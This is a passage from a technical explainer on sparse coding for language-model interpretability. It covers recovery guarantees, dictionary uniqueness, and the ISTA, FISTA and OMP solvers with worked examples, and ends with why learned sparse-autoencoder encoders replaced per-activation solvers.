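| Spark | Unique if k < spark/2 | NP-hard | 3 |
| Coherence μ | Unique, and found by L1 and OMP, if k < ½(1 + 1/μ) | Easy | 0.8 |
| Restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ | Unique if below 1; found by L1 if below 0.414 | NP-hard | 0.8 for k = 1 |
| Largest share of e's L1 norm in k entries | Found by L1 exactly when below ½ | NP-hard | 0.42 for k = 1; 0.75 for k = 2 |

These tests can be too strict. In the third row, the three atoms fail the 0.414 test for k = 1, even though L1 recovers every one-atom code.

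Activations are unlikely to be exact sums of a few atoms. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* extends the L1 result to noisy data, again using restricted isometry constants. If the noise has length at most ε, the recovered code is the one with the smallest L1 norm among all codes whose reconstruction is within ε of x. Its error is at most a constant times ε, and no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise of that size.

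### Compressed sensing and linear recovery

Compressed sensing is the study of how to reconstruct a sparse signal from far fewer measurements than it has coordinates. Its central result is that a random dictionary very probably allows L1 to recover every code with k active atoms once

n ≥ C k log(m/k),

where C is a constant. The number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. This is the main mathematical reason to think that a layer could represent far more features than it has dimensions.

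L1 minimisation is nonlinear, but the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that x = Df. Linear accessibility means that each feature can be read off as bᵢ·x with a small error, where bᵢ is a fixed vector called a linear probe. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation.

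If the probe for feature i is simply its atom, the reading is

dᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other active features. When coefficients are at most 1, it is smaller than kμ, so an error below ε is certain if μ is at most ε/k. Random atoms reach a coherence of μ in roughly (log m)/μ² dimensions, and substituting ε/k for μ gives a requirement of about k² log m. Better probes can't improve on this much. Garg and colleagues prove that any set of linear probes that works for every combination of k features needs at least on the order of

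(k²/log k) log(m/k)

dimensions. The same limit applies to on-or-off features read by a probe with a bias and a ReLU, which is how a standard sparse autoencoder computes its code.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has a hidden size of 4,096. Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they show how the two requirements scale, but not whether 4,096 dimensions are more than enough for nonlinear recovery.

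The linear requirement is also a worst case, since it covers every possible combination of features, including those whose interference all points the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how often the readings are accurate for one given combination when the atoms are random. Interference terms then tend to cancel, and without noise

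n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

dimensions are enough to keep all the errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This grows with k rather than k². Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for on-or-off features read by a ReLU with a bias. In suitable dictionaries, recovery works for up to about n/log m active features when the combination is random, but only about √n when it must work for every combination.

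Constants also matter. For a million features with 100 active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' construction, which covers all combinations of active features, gives about 2.6 million for the same values. With 4,096 dimensions and the other values unchanged, Vompa's formula covers 26 active features.

Neither case describes language very well, because features do not combine at random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so that each increases the other's readout. Unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July", then become the difficult ones.

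### Uniqueness of the dictionary

These results all assume that D is known. When D is unknown, the order and scale of its atoms are always ambiguous, and the remaining question is whether D is otherwise unique.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that enough suitable data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. Their theorem assumes that there is no noise, that every code has at most k active atoms, and that no two such codes give the same x, which is the spark condition above. It requires only that a competing dictionary have m atoms and reproduce all the data using at most k of them per vector.

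When k = 1, every data vector is a multiple of one atom, so any competing dictionary must have an atom along each direction in the data. If there are m directions and m atoms, its atoms must lie along exactly those directions. In the earlier example where PCA failed, three data vectors, one along each atom, are therefore enough to determine the dictionary. If each data vector instead combined two of those atoms, the spark condition would fail, and any two linearly independent atoms could reconstruct every point in the plane.

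For larger k, the proof uses subspaces. Vectors that use the same k atoms span a k-dimensional subspace, and if there are enough of these vectors, some k atoms of the competing dictionary must span the same subspace. Overlaps between these subspaces then isolate individual atoms. For example, 100 atoms can be arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, with each data vector using the ten atoms of one row or one column. Each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column, so these 20 combinations are enough to tell all the atoms apart.

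The grid example comes from *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016), which extends the theorem to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. The paper also allows for a wrong guess about the number of atoms. A dictionary with too few atoms cannot fit the data closely, and one with too many still contains some of the true atoms, up to noise. In the grid example, a dictionary of 110 atoms must include at least 90 of the original 100, again up to noise.

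These theorems apply to any solution that fits the data, but do not provide a practical way to find one. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, study the L1 objective that Mairal and colleagues' online algorithm minimises. They prove that, with high probability, it has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with noise and some outliers that do not fit the model. The distance shrinks to zero as the noise and the L1 penalty do. Unlike most earlier work, their proof does not require the active coefficients to be independent. But they do not prove that an algorithm will reach this minimum, or that it is the lowest one. Other researchers had already found polynomial-time algorithms with their own guarantees, though Gribonval and colleagues noted that these had yet to be tested on practical problems.

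### Assumptions that activations need not meet

These theorems require far more data than can be collected in practice. One version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses k + 1 random vectors for every possible set of k atoms, or about 10⁴⁴⁴ vectors for a million atoms with 100 active. Gribonval and colleagues' result requires a number of samples proportional to nm³, where n is the dimension of the data and m is the number of atoms. For a 512-dimensional layer and only 4,096 atoms, nm³ is about 35 trillion activations, before multiplying by the constant of proportionality.

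The theorems also require more varied combinations of features than language may provide. If two features always occur together in varying proportions, the data determine only the plane they span, and any two directions in that plane give equally sparse codes. If the proportions are fixed, a single merged atom gives a sparser code than the two true ones. More data of the same kind would not help in either case.

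Real features may also overlap too much. The theorem of Gribonval and colleagues requires a cumulative coherence of at most ¼. In 4,096 dimensions, a large dictionary whose atoms all overlap equally, and as little as possible, meets this requirement only when about 16 or fewer atoms are active. Features with related meanings and similar directions would lower that number. The theorem also requires every active coefficient to exceed some minimum size, but a feature in a language model could be present at any strength. No one knows the true k or m for a language model, or whether its activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

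These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery can succeed even when they are not met. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half as many numbers, much as superposition would compress features. Sparse coding on the compressed patches produced atoms that looked random. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented patterns, even though no image collection comes near the sample sizes the theorem requires. Interpretability researchers have no uncompressed originals to compare with, so they rely on weaker checks, such as whether separate training runs find the same atoms.

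## How ISTA and orthogonal matching pursuit find a code

Trying every set of atoms is impractical, so sparse inference relies on two families of faster solvers. The first minimises an objective based on the L1 norm, which makes the problem convex. Its simplest widely used method is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). The second family is greedy and selects one atom at a time without considering later selections. Its standard method is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP).

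### Basis pursuit and the lasso

*Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) introduced the name basis pursuit for the problem of minimising ‖f‖₁ subject to Df = x. The paper solved it as a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, by writing each coefficient as the difference between two non-negative numbers. A linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than equations. Since Df = x has n equations, basis pursuit can always find a solution with at most n active atoms, however large the dictionary.

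For noisy data, they relaxed the constraint and minimised

½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

This is the L1 form of the sparse coding objective with D held fixed. Statisticians call it the lasso, the name Robert Tibshirani gave it in 1996. In the Bayesian argument, λ was σ²/b, which depends on the typical size of the coefficients. Chen and colleagues instead proposed λ = σ√(2 ln m), which depends on the number of atoms. If x is pure noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, its inner product with each atom also has standard deviation σ. The largest of m such products rarely exceeds this λ by much, so noise alone seldom activates an atom. With 1,000 atoms and σ = 0.1, λ is about 0.37.

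General-purpose solvers for linear programs scale poorly to large dictionaries. For a signal with 8,192 samples, Chen and colleagues had to solve a program with 212,992 variables. They could solve it approximately because their atoms were wavelet packets, for which fast algorithms multiply by D and Dᵀ without storing either matrix. A learned dictionary usually lacks the structure these algorithms need. Beck and Teboulle (2009) note in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* that methods using only function values and gradients are often the only practical option for large problems.

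### Deriving the ISTA update

The squared error has gradient −Dᵀ(x − Df) with respect to f, so gradient descent could minimise it on its own. The L1 norm has a corner wherever a coefficient is zero, so it has no gradient there. ISTA therefore takes a gradient step on the squared error and then handles the L1 penalty exactly in a separate step.

If the code changes from f to f + v, the squared error becomes

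½‖x − Df‖² − v·Dᵀ(x − Df) + ½‖Dv‖².

Only the last term makes the best change in one coefficient depend on the changes in the others. Let L be the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is the largest factor by which D can multiply the squared length of a vector. Then ‖Dv‖² is at most L‖v‖², so replacing ½‖Dv‖² with (L/2)‖v‖² gives an upper bound on the objective that is exact at v = 0. ISTA moves to the code that minimises this bound. Completing the square shows that the new code f′ minimises

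(L/2)‖f′ − z‖² + λ‖f′‖₁, where z = f + (1/L)Dᵀ(x − Df).

The vector z is the result of an ordinary gradient step of size 1/L. The coefficients no longer interact, so for each one it remains to find the number u that minimises

½(u − zᵢ)² + (λ/L)|u|.

For positive u, the derivative is u − zᵢ + λ/L, which is zero at u = zᵢ − λ/L. This solution is positive only if zᵢ exceeds λ/L. The negative case mirrors it, and for any zᵢ between −λ/L and λ/L the minimum is at u = 0. The resulting function is the soft threshold,

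soft(z, τ) = sign(z) × max(|z| − τ, 0).

With τ = 0.1, it turns 0.6 into 0.5, −0.6 into −0.5 and 0.06 into 0. The complete ISTA update is

f ← soft(f + (1/L)Dᵀ(x − Df), λ/L).

If the coefficients must be non-negative, the soft threshold becomes max(z − τ, 0), which is a ReLU with a bias of −τ.

When the atoms are mutually perpendicular, DᵀD is the identity matrix and L is 1. The gradient step then gives z = Dᵀx from any starting point, and one iteration solves the problem. Overlapping atoms require repeated iterations and smaller steps. Because every atom has length one, the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to m. At most n of these eigenvalues are non-zero, so L is at least m/n. A dictionary with ten times as many atoms as dimensions therefore needs a step size of 0.1 or less under this rule.

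Any fixed step size below 2/L also guarantees convergence, but larger steps can diverge. L may be slow to compute for a large dictionary, so Beck and Teboulle describe a version that starts with a guess for L and increases it until the upper bound holds at the new code.

### ISTA on the three-atom example

The dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows how ISTA behaves when atoms overlap. The eigenvalues of DᵀD are 2, 1 and 0, so L = 2 and the step size is 0.5. The input is x = (1.2, 1.6), and setting λ = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.1.

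ISTA starts from f = 0. The inner products of x with the atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Half of each gives z = (0.6, 0.8, 1), and the soft threshold subtracts 0.1 from each entry to give the code (0.5, 0.7, 0.9). This code reconstructs x as (1.04, 1.42) and leaves a residual of (0.16, 0.18), whose inner products with the atoms are 0.16, 0.18 and 0.24. Adding half of each to the code and subtracting 0.1 again gives (0.48, 0.69, 0.92).

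| Iteration | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.449 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.690 | 0.920 | 0.447 |
| 20 | 0.256 | 0.408 | 1.280 | 0.418 |
| 41 | 0.004 | 0.072 | 1.700 | 0.385 |
| 42 | 0 | 0.056 | 1.720 | 0.383 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 1.779 | 0.380 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.800 | 0.380 |

The first iteration achieves 96% of the possible reduction in the objective, but ISTA needs another 45 iterations to remove the two wrong atoms. Soon each iteration lowers f₁ by 0.012 and f₂ by 0.016 while raising f₃ by 0.02. Because 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ = d₃, this exchange doesn't change the reconstruction Df. It only reduces the L1 norm, by 0.008 per iteration, so the penalty alone drives it. With λ = 0.02 instead of 0.2, ISTA would need about 500 iterations to remove the same two atoms.

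Once only d₃ is active, the remaining error halves at each iteration. The coefficient settles at 1.8 instead of 2 because the L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the right atoms.

A code solves the L1 problem if every active atom has an inner product of λ with the residual (or −λ, if its coefficient is negative) and no inactive atom has one larger than λ in absolute value. The code 1.8d₃ passes this test. Its residual is (0.12, 0.16), which has inner products of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.2 with the three atoms.

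### Convergence rates and FISTA

Beck and Teboulle prove that after t iterations of ISTA, starting from f⁽⁰⁾, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most

L‖f⁽⁰⁾ − f*‖²/(2t),

where f* is an optimal code. Ten times the guaranteed accuracy therefore takes ten times as many iterations. Their fast version, FISTA, improves the bound to

2L‖f⁽⁰⁾ − f*‖²/(t + 1)²,

so that ten times the accuracy takes only about three times as many.

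FISTA adds momentum, an idea that it takes from a method Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 for smooth functions. Instead of applying the ISTA update to the latest code, it applies the update to a point slightly further along in the direction of the last move:

y = f⁽ᵗ⁾ + ((θₜ − 1)/θₜ₊₁)(f⁽ᵗ⁾ − f⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).

The numbers θₜ start at 1 and follow the rule θₜ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4θₜ²))/2. The weight on the last move is 0 after the first iteration, 0.28 after the second and 0.43 after the third, and it approaches 1. The extra work is negligible.

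In the three-atom example, ISTA makes almost the same small move dozens of times, so FISTA's momentum helps a lot. FISTA removes d₁ at iteration 16 and d₂ at iteration 17, compared with 42 and 46 for ISTA. FISTA then overshoots, taking f₃ to 1.86 before settling at 1.8. ISTA never increases the objective from one iteration to the next, but FISTA can, and here it does at iteration 18.

When Beck and Teboulle removed blur from a 256 × 256 photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective value in 100 iterations than ISTA did in 1,000. In a smaller test with no penalty and a known solution, FISTA needed 275 iterations to match ISTA's result after 10,000.

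The bounds can be very pessimistic. In the three-atom example, they guarantee an objective within 0.001 of the minimum only after 3,240 iterations of ISTA or 113 of FISTA, but ISTA gets there in 45. They also apply only to the objective, and a code with a nearly optimal objective can still use the wrong atoms. At iteration 41, the objective is within 1.3% of its minimum, yet all three atoms are still active.

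### The locally competitive algorithm

Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed a neural version of L1 inference in 2008, the locally competitive algorithm. It assigns each atom a unit with an internal state uᵢ and an output fᵢ = soft(uᵢ, λ). The state changes continuously at a rate proportional to

dᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ)fⱼ.

The input x drives each unit in proportion to how well the unit's atom matches it, and active units inhibit others whose atoms point in similar directions. Units below the threshold output zero, so they don't inhibit others. When the states stop changing, the outputs minimise the same objective as ISTA. In the example, the states settle at 0.12, 0.16 and 2. Only the third exceeds the threshold of 0.2, and its output is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.

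### Matching pursuit

Greedy methods work with L0 more directly, by building the set of active atoms one at a time. Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced the basic version to signal processing. It starts with f = 0 and a residual r = x, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the inner product dᵢ·r for every atom.
2. Choose the atom j whose inner product has the largest absolute value.
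3. Add dⱼ·r to the coefficient fⱼ, and subtract (dⱼ·r)dⱼ from the residual.
4. Stop if the residual is short enough or the code has reached its maximum number of atoms. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Each round reduces the squared length of the residual by (dⱼ·r)², the most that any single atom could remove. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the inner products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Matching pursuit chooses d₃ with a coefficient of 2, which leaves no residual, so it finishes in one round.

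For x = (1, 1), the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the first choice is again d₃. Subtracting 1.4d₃ leaves (0.16, −0.12). The second round adds d₁ with a coefficient of 0.16, and the third adds d₂ with −0.12. The final code, (0.16, −0.12, 1.4), is exact but uses all three atoms, although two would have been enough. This happens because 1.4 is the best coefficient for d₃ alone, but not once d₁ joins the code.

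If d₂ were missing from the dictionary, matching pursuit would never finish. It would alternate between d₁ and d₃, and each correction would leave 60% of the previous error.

### What the refit adds

Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, fixed this problem by recalculating all the coefficients whenever an atom joins the code. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, also developed an orthogonalised version, and statisticians had used essentially the same procedure since at least the 1960s under the name forward stepwise regression. OMP starts with f = 0, r = x and an empty set S of selected atoms, and repeats these steps:

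1. Compute the inner product dᵢ·r for every atom outside S.
2. Add the atom with the largest absolute inner product to S.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms in S together, by least squares, to make ‖x − Df‖ as small as possible.
4. Set r = x − Df.
5. Stop if r is short enough or S has reached its maximum size. Otherwise, return to step 1.

After the refit, the residual is perpendicular to every selected atom, so no combination of those atoms can reduce it further. In matching pursuit, the residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the most recent atom. Each new atom in OMP is linearly independent of the earlier ones, because it has a nonzero inner product with the residual and they do not. OMP therefore never selects the same atom twice, and it needs at most n rounds to reconstruct any x that the dictionary can represent.

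For x = (1.2, 1.6), OMP, like matching pursuit, finds 2d₃ in one round. The coefficient is 2 rather than 1.8 because there is no penalty. For x = (1, 1), OMP also begins with 1.4d₃ and then chooses d₁. The refit changes the coefficient of d₃ from 1.4 to 1.25 and sets that of d₁ to 0.25. The residual is then zero, and the code has two atoms instead of three.

### When the first choice is wrong

OMP's refit corrects coefficients but never removes an atom. If the network formed (1, 1) by activating features 1 and 2, OMP wrongly chooses d₃ in the first round and keeps it. L1 minimisation also chooses d₁ and d₃, and with λ = 0.2 it gives 0.125d₁ + 1.125d₃.

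In other cases only the greedy method fails. Chen and colleagues combined two cosine waves of very similar frequency and decomposed the result with a finely spaced dictionary of cosines. Matching pursuit first selected a frequency between the two true ones, then added a series of corrections with alternating signs. Basis pursuit found the two original frequencies.

They also constructed an extreme case for OMP. The dictionary has 1,024 atoms in 1,024 dimensions, and the signal is an equal mixture of the first ten. Each of the other 1,014 atoms combines some of that mixture with a component of its own, and has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the signal, compared with about 0.32 for each of the ten correct atoms. OMP selects all 1,014 wrong atoms before any correct one. The atoms are linearly independent, so the signal has only one exact code, and the difficulty is entirely in finding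 it.

The coherence guarantee does not cover this example, because the largest overlap between two atoms is 0.2, which limits the guarantee to codes with one or two atoms. But OMP and basis pursuit often recover the code even when the guarantee does not apply. Bruckstein and colleagues tested both on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees success only for one-atom codes. In 100 trials at each level of sparsity, both methods recovered codes with as many as 26 active atoms, and OMP did somewhat better overall. The active atoms and their coefficients were random, so the experiment did not include anything like Chen's deliberately misleading atoms.

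Noise tightens the guarantee for OMP. If the noise has length at most ε and the smallest active coefficient has absolute value f_min, Bruckstein and colleagues give the condition

k < ½(1 + 1/μ) − ε/(μf_min)

for finding exactly the right k atoms, provided OMP stops once the residual is no longer than ε. With a coherence of 0.05, the guarantee covers ten active atoms when there is no noise. With ε = 0.1 and a smallest coefficient of 0.5, it covers six. A weakly active feature therefore makes the whole code harder to guarantee, even if all the others are strong.

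### A method between the two families

Least-angle regression, which Mairal and colleagues used for online dictionary learning, selects atoms much as OMP does but stops fitting their coefficients sooner. OMP refits until the selected atoms have no correlation with the residual. Least-angle regression stops when an unselected atom matches the residual as well as the selected ones do, and then adds that atom. Bruckstein and colleagues explain that also allowing atoms to leave the code turns this into an exact solver for the L1 problem.

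For x = (1.2, 1.6), the method starts with d₃ and raises its coefficient from zero. The inner product between d₃ and the residual is 2 − f₃, which stays larger than the inner products for the other two atoms. It falls to λ = 0.2 when f₃ = 1.8, which is the L1 solution. The method reaches this solution in one step and never activates the other two atoms, which ISTA takes 46 iterations to remove.

### The cost of one iteration

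For an arbitrary dictionary, most of the computation in every method is multiplication by D or Dᵀ. Multiplying either matrix by a vector with no zeros takes nm multiplications. In the table, k is the number of atoms currently in the code, and the operation counts omit minor terms.

| Method | Multiplications in one iteration | Number of iterations |
|---|---|---|
| ISTA | Up to 2nm | Error bound falls as 1/t |
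| FISTA | Up to 2nm | Error bound falls as 1/t² |
| Matching pursuit | nm | May have no limit |
| OMP | nm, plus a multiple of nk + k² for the refit | One per selected atom |

ISTA multiplies by D to compute the reconstruction and by Dᵀ to compare the residual with the atoms. When only k coefficients are non-zero, the reconstruction takes nk multiplications, and the total per iteration falls to n(m + k). OMP also compares the residual with every atom. Refitting the coefficients from scratch each time would take a lot of computation, but Pati and colleagues show how to update the previous solution when an atom is added. Gradient pursuit, a variant that takes less computation, replaces the exact refit with a gradient step.

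For image patches with 100 pixels, 200 atoms and 10 active atoms, one ISTA iteration takes 40,000 multiplications. A complete OMP run takes about 200,000, plus a small number for the refits, roughly as many as five ISTA iterations. ISTA compares more favorably as the codes become less sparse, because the number of OMP rounds grows with k.

The measured amount of computation also depends heavily on the signal. Pati and colleagues compared matching pursuit and OMP on a dictionary of 351 wavelets. On one signal, OMP needed fewer rounds than matching pursuit but three to eight times as much computation to reach the same error. On another signal, which was an exact combination of three atoms, OMP finished in three rounds and matching pursuit took about 20 times as much computation as OMP.

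## Why a learned encoder replaced the solver

ISTA and OMP search for each activation's code from scratch. Dictionary learning multiplies this work, because it needs codes for all the training data and new ones whenever the dictionary changes. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with an encoder, a function that computes a code directly from each activation using one shared set of trainable weights.

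Replacing a search with a trained function is called amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later predictions. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, uses the broader term amortised optimisation for methods that learn to predict the solutions of many similar optimisation problems. In one of Amos's examples, on images of handwritten digits, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that amortisation is most attractive when the dataset is large and the dictionary highly overcomplete, as with language model activations.

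The sparse autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues computes a code f and a reconstruction x̂ as

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

W is an m × n matrix of encoder weights, b is a list of m biases, and c is the fixed offset. The decoder weights D are the dictionary. A latent is a hidden unit together with its row of W, its bias and its atom. Gradient descent adjusts W, b, c and D together during training to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of f.

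### What a solver would have cost

Bricken and colleagues decomposed activations from n = 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to m = 131,072 atoms and training on 8 billion activations. These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much computation ISTA or OMP would have needed on the same problem. The estimate is arithmetic, not a measurement. It counts each multiplication and each addition as one operation, so its totals are double the multiplication counts given earlier for the solvers. It treats all matrices and codes as having no zeros, and leaves out the computation needed to run the language model. It also assumes 100 iterations of ISTA, 64 active atoms for OMP, and a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of the peak speed of an Nvidia A100.

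| Task | Operations per activation | Cost relative to one encoder pass | Time for 8 billion activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder pass | 2nm = 134 million | 1 | 3 hours |
| One training step of the autoencoder | 12nm = 805 million | 6 | 18 hours |
| OMP with 64 active atoms | 128nm = 8.6 billion | 64 | 8 days |
| ISTA with 100 iterations | 400nm = 26.8 billion | 200 | 25 days |
| One training step with ISTA | 404nm = 27.1 billion | 202 | 25 days |

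An encoder pass needs one multiplication by a large matrix and an ISTA iteration needs two, so 100 iterations take 200 times as much computation. Skipping the zeros in the sparse code would roughly halve ISTA's computation, although it would save less time than that on graphics processors.

One hundred iterations may not be enough. With 256 times as many atoms as dimensions, L is at least 256, so ISTA's step size is at most 1/256. After 100 iterations, Beck and Teboulle's bound on the remaining error in the objective is therefore at least 1.28‖f*‖² for ISTA. For FISTA, which needs about the same computation per iteration, the bound is at least 0.05‖f*‖². A later experiment on the language model GPT-2 also used 100 inference steps.

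ISTA takes 200 times as many operations as the encoder to compute codes, but the difference is smaller in training. A training step for the autoencoder takes 4nm operations to run the encoder and decoder, plus about 8nm to compute gradients. With ISTA, a step takes 400nm operations to compute the code and only about 4nm more to update the dictionary. Training with ISTA therefore takes about 34 times as many operations as training the autoencoder.

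Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured both ratios on a smaller problem in *Beyond SAEs*. They replaced the encoder with 30 iterations of FISTA, followed by 5 steps that refit the active coefficients without the L1 penalty. For activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, with 768 dimensions and 12,288 atoms, computing a code took 1,302 million operations per token, 69 times the 18.9 million for an encoder pass. A whole training step took 1,397 million operations instead of 113 million, or 12 times as many, and the measured training time was 11 times as long. At the speeds they recorded on one Nvidia H100, training on their 500 million tokens would take about 87 minutes with the solver and 8 minutes with the encoder, again leaving out the language model.

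### Why OMP is slower than its operation count

OMP appears to need less computation than ISTA in the table, but it suits modern hardware less well because its rounds must run one after another for each activation, even though the processor can work on many activations in parallel. The 64 refits add only a few million operations if each one updates the previous solution.

Mendoza-Smith (2026) timed the encoder and OMP in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, using a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with 64 active atoms per code. On one Nvidia A10G, the encoder processed about 2.2 million tokens per second and OMP processed 207. Based on arithmetic alone, the encoder should be about 64 times faster, but it was nearly 11,000 times faster. At those speeds, 8 billion activations would take the encoder an hour and OMP about 15 months. But the implementation matters a great deal. With custom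 code and a special dictionary whose atoms had only seven non-zero entries each, OMP reached 13,000 tokens per second on the same hardware.

A standard way to speed up matching pursuit is to compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms in advance. When the method subtracts a multiple a of atom dⱼ from the residual, the inner product of atom dᵢ with the residual falls by a(dᵢ·dⱼ). With dᵢ·dⱼ in memory, updating all m inner products takes about 2m operations instead of 2nm. OMP can use the same table, but each round takes somewhat more work because every refit changes several coefficients.

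For 131,072 atoms, the table has 17 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 69 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory, while the dictionary itself takes up 0.27 GB. The table also becomes out of date whenever the dictionary changes, and recomputing it takes as much computation as 131,072 encoder passes. Bricken and colleagues updated their autoencoder after every 8,192 activations. Recomputing the table that often would add the equivalent of 16 encoder passes per activation. The approach therefore works better with smaller dictionaries and less frequent updates.

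### Why K-SVD fits such data badly

Another problem with K-SVD is that its dictionary update requires storing all the data and codes. With 64 active atoms per activation, the codes for 8 billion activations would take about 4 TB, counting four bytes for each coefficient and four for its position. The activations would take another 16 TB.

On average, each atom would appear in 3.9 million of those codes, and its error matrix alone would be 8 GB. In every round, K-SVD would have to find the best single direction for each of 131,072 such matrices. It would have to process them one at a time, because each update uses the atoms and coefficients that the previous updates produced. Working on one batch at a time avoids the storage problem but leaves little data for each atom. In a batch of 65,536 activations, an atom would be active 32 times on average, and a feature present on one token in 100,000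 would usually not appear.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) showed in *DB-KSVD* that better engineering can make K-SVD much faster. They computed the inner products between atoms in advance, used matching pursuit for the codes, and processed the data in batches of 65,536. They also updated many atoms at once, each on a separate processor thread with its own copy of the current dictionary. With these parallel updates the algorithm is no longer exactly K-SVD, but they found that it converged almost as quickly. A run on 2.6 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms and 20 active atoms per code, took about 8 minutes, while they estimated that an ordinary implementation would need more than 30 days.

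Their dataset was about 3,000 times smaller than the 8 billion activations Bricken and colleagues used. If running time grew in proportion to the data, the larger dataset would take about 17 days with the same 4,096 atoms, and longer with a larger dictionary.

### What "too slow" means

Finding a code separately for each activation takes a lot of computation but is not impossible, so Barez and colleagues' claim that it "does not scale to modern language models" is too strong if taken literally. Choi and colleagues trained this way on hundreds of millions of tokens, although only with small models, and Valentin and colleagues applied a version of K-SVD to a model with about two billion parameters. During inference, activations can also be processed independently, so 34 processors could finish in 18 hours a job that takes one processor 25 days.

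The extra computation matters because researchers usually train more than one dictionary. Bricken and colleagues published features from 90 dictionaries that varied in size, sparsity penalty and random seed. After training, people still need codes for new text, and the relevant ratio for that is 200 rather than 34. The computation and memory required also grow with the language model. Bricken and colleagues considered an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. The autoencoder would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought that training it might take more computation than training the language model had. A table of inner products for the dictionary's million atoms would take 4 TB.

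Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing the autoencoder, and compared the two approaches in early experiments on toy problems and small image models. One reason they gave for their choice was scale. They believed that describing the features of a model trained on varied text required a very large dataset, and they found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. This is plausible given how rare some features are. In one of their dictionaries, many of the interpretable latents were active on about one token in 100,000. Such a feature would appear about 80,000 times in 8 billion activations, but only 26 times in 2.6 million. They also chose the autoencoder because they worried that the solvers might be "too strong" and find features the network itself cannot use.

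They also reported that standard dictionary learning had significant problems with overfitting, meaning it fitted the training data in ways that did not carry over to new data. In an extreme case, if there are at least as many atoms as activations, one can rescale each activation to length one and use it as an atom. Each code then reconstructs its activation exactly with one active atom, but the dictionary has captured nothing general. A solver can use such atoms freely because it chooses each code separately. An encoder has to produce all its codes with one set of weights, which makes this kind of overfitting harder but not impossible. If this was the problem, more data would be the natural remedy, but running a solver on more data takes a lot of computation.

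### How encoders came to work without a solver

Learned encoders for sparse codes long predate their use on language models. Amos distinguishes two ways to train a model that amortises an optimisation. The model can imitate solutions that a solver has already found, or it can minimise the original objective directly. The early encoders relied at least partly on imitation, so they still needed a solver during training.

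In 2006, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder together on image patches and handwritten digits. For each input, the encoder produced an initial code, which gradient descent then adjusted to reconstruct the input well while staying close to the initial code. The decoder learned to reconstruct the input from the adjusted code, and the encoder learned to predict that code. As the encoder improved during training, this search for a better code gradually became unnecessary.

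Koray Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and Yann LeCun applied the same idea to the L1 objective in a method called predictive sparse decomposition. For each input, it minimises

½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁ + α‖f − g(x)‖²

over the code f, where g is the encoder and α sets how strongly the code and the encoder's prediction pull on each other. The method then holds f fixed and takes a gradient step on D and on the weights of g. With α = 0, this would be ordinary sparse coding and the encoder would learn nothing. After training, g(x) alone gives the code. The encoder was a single layer with a smooth, S-shaped nonlinearity, so its outputs were generally small rather than exactly zero.

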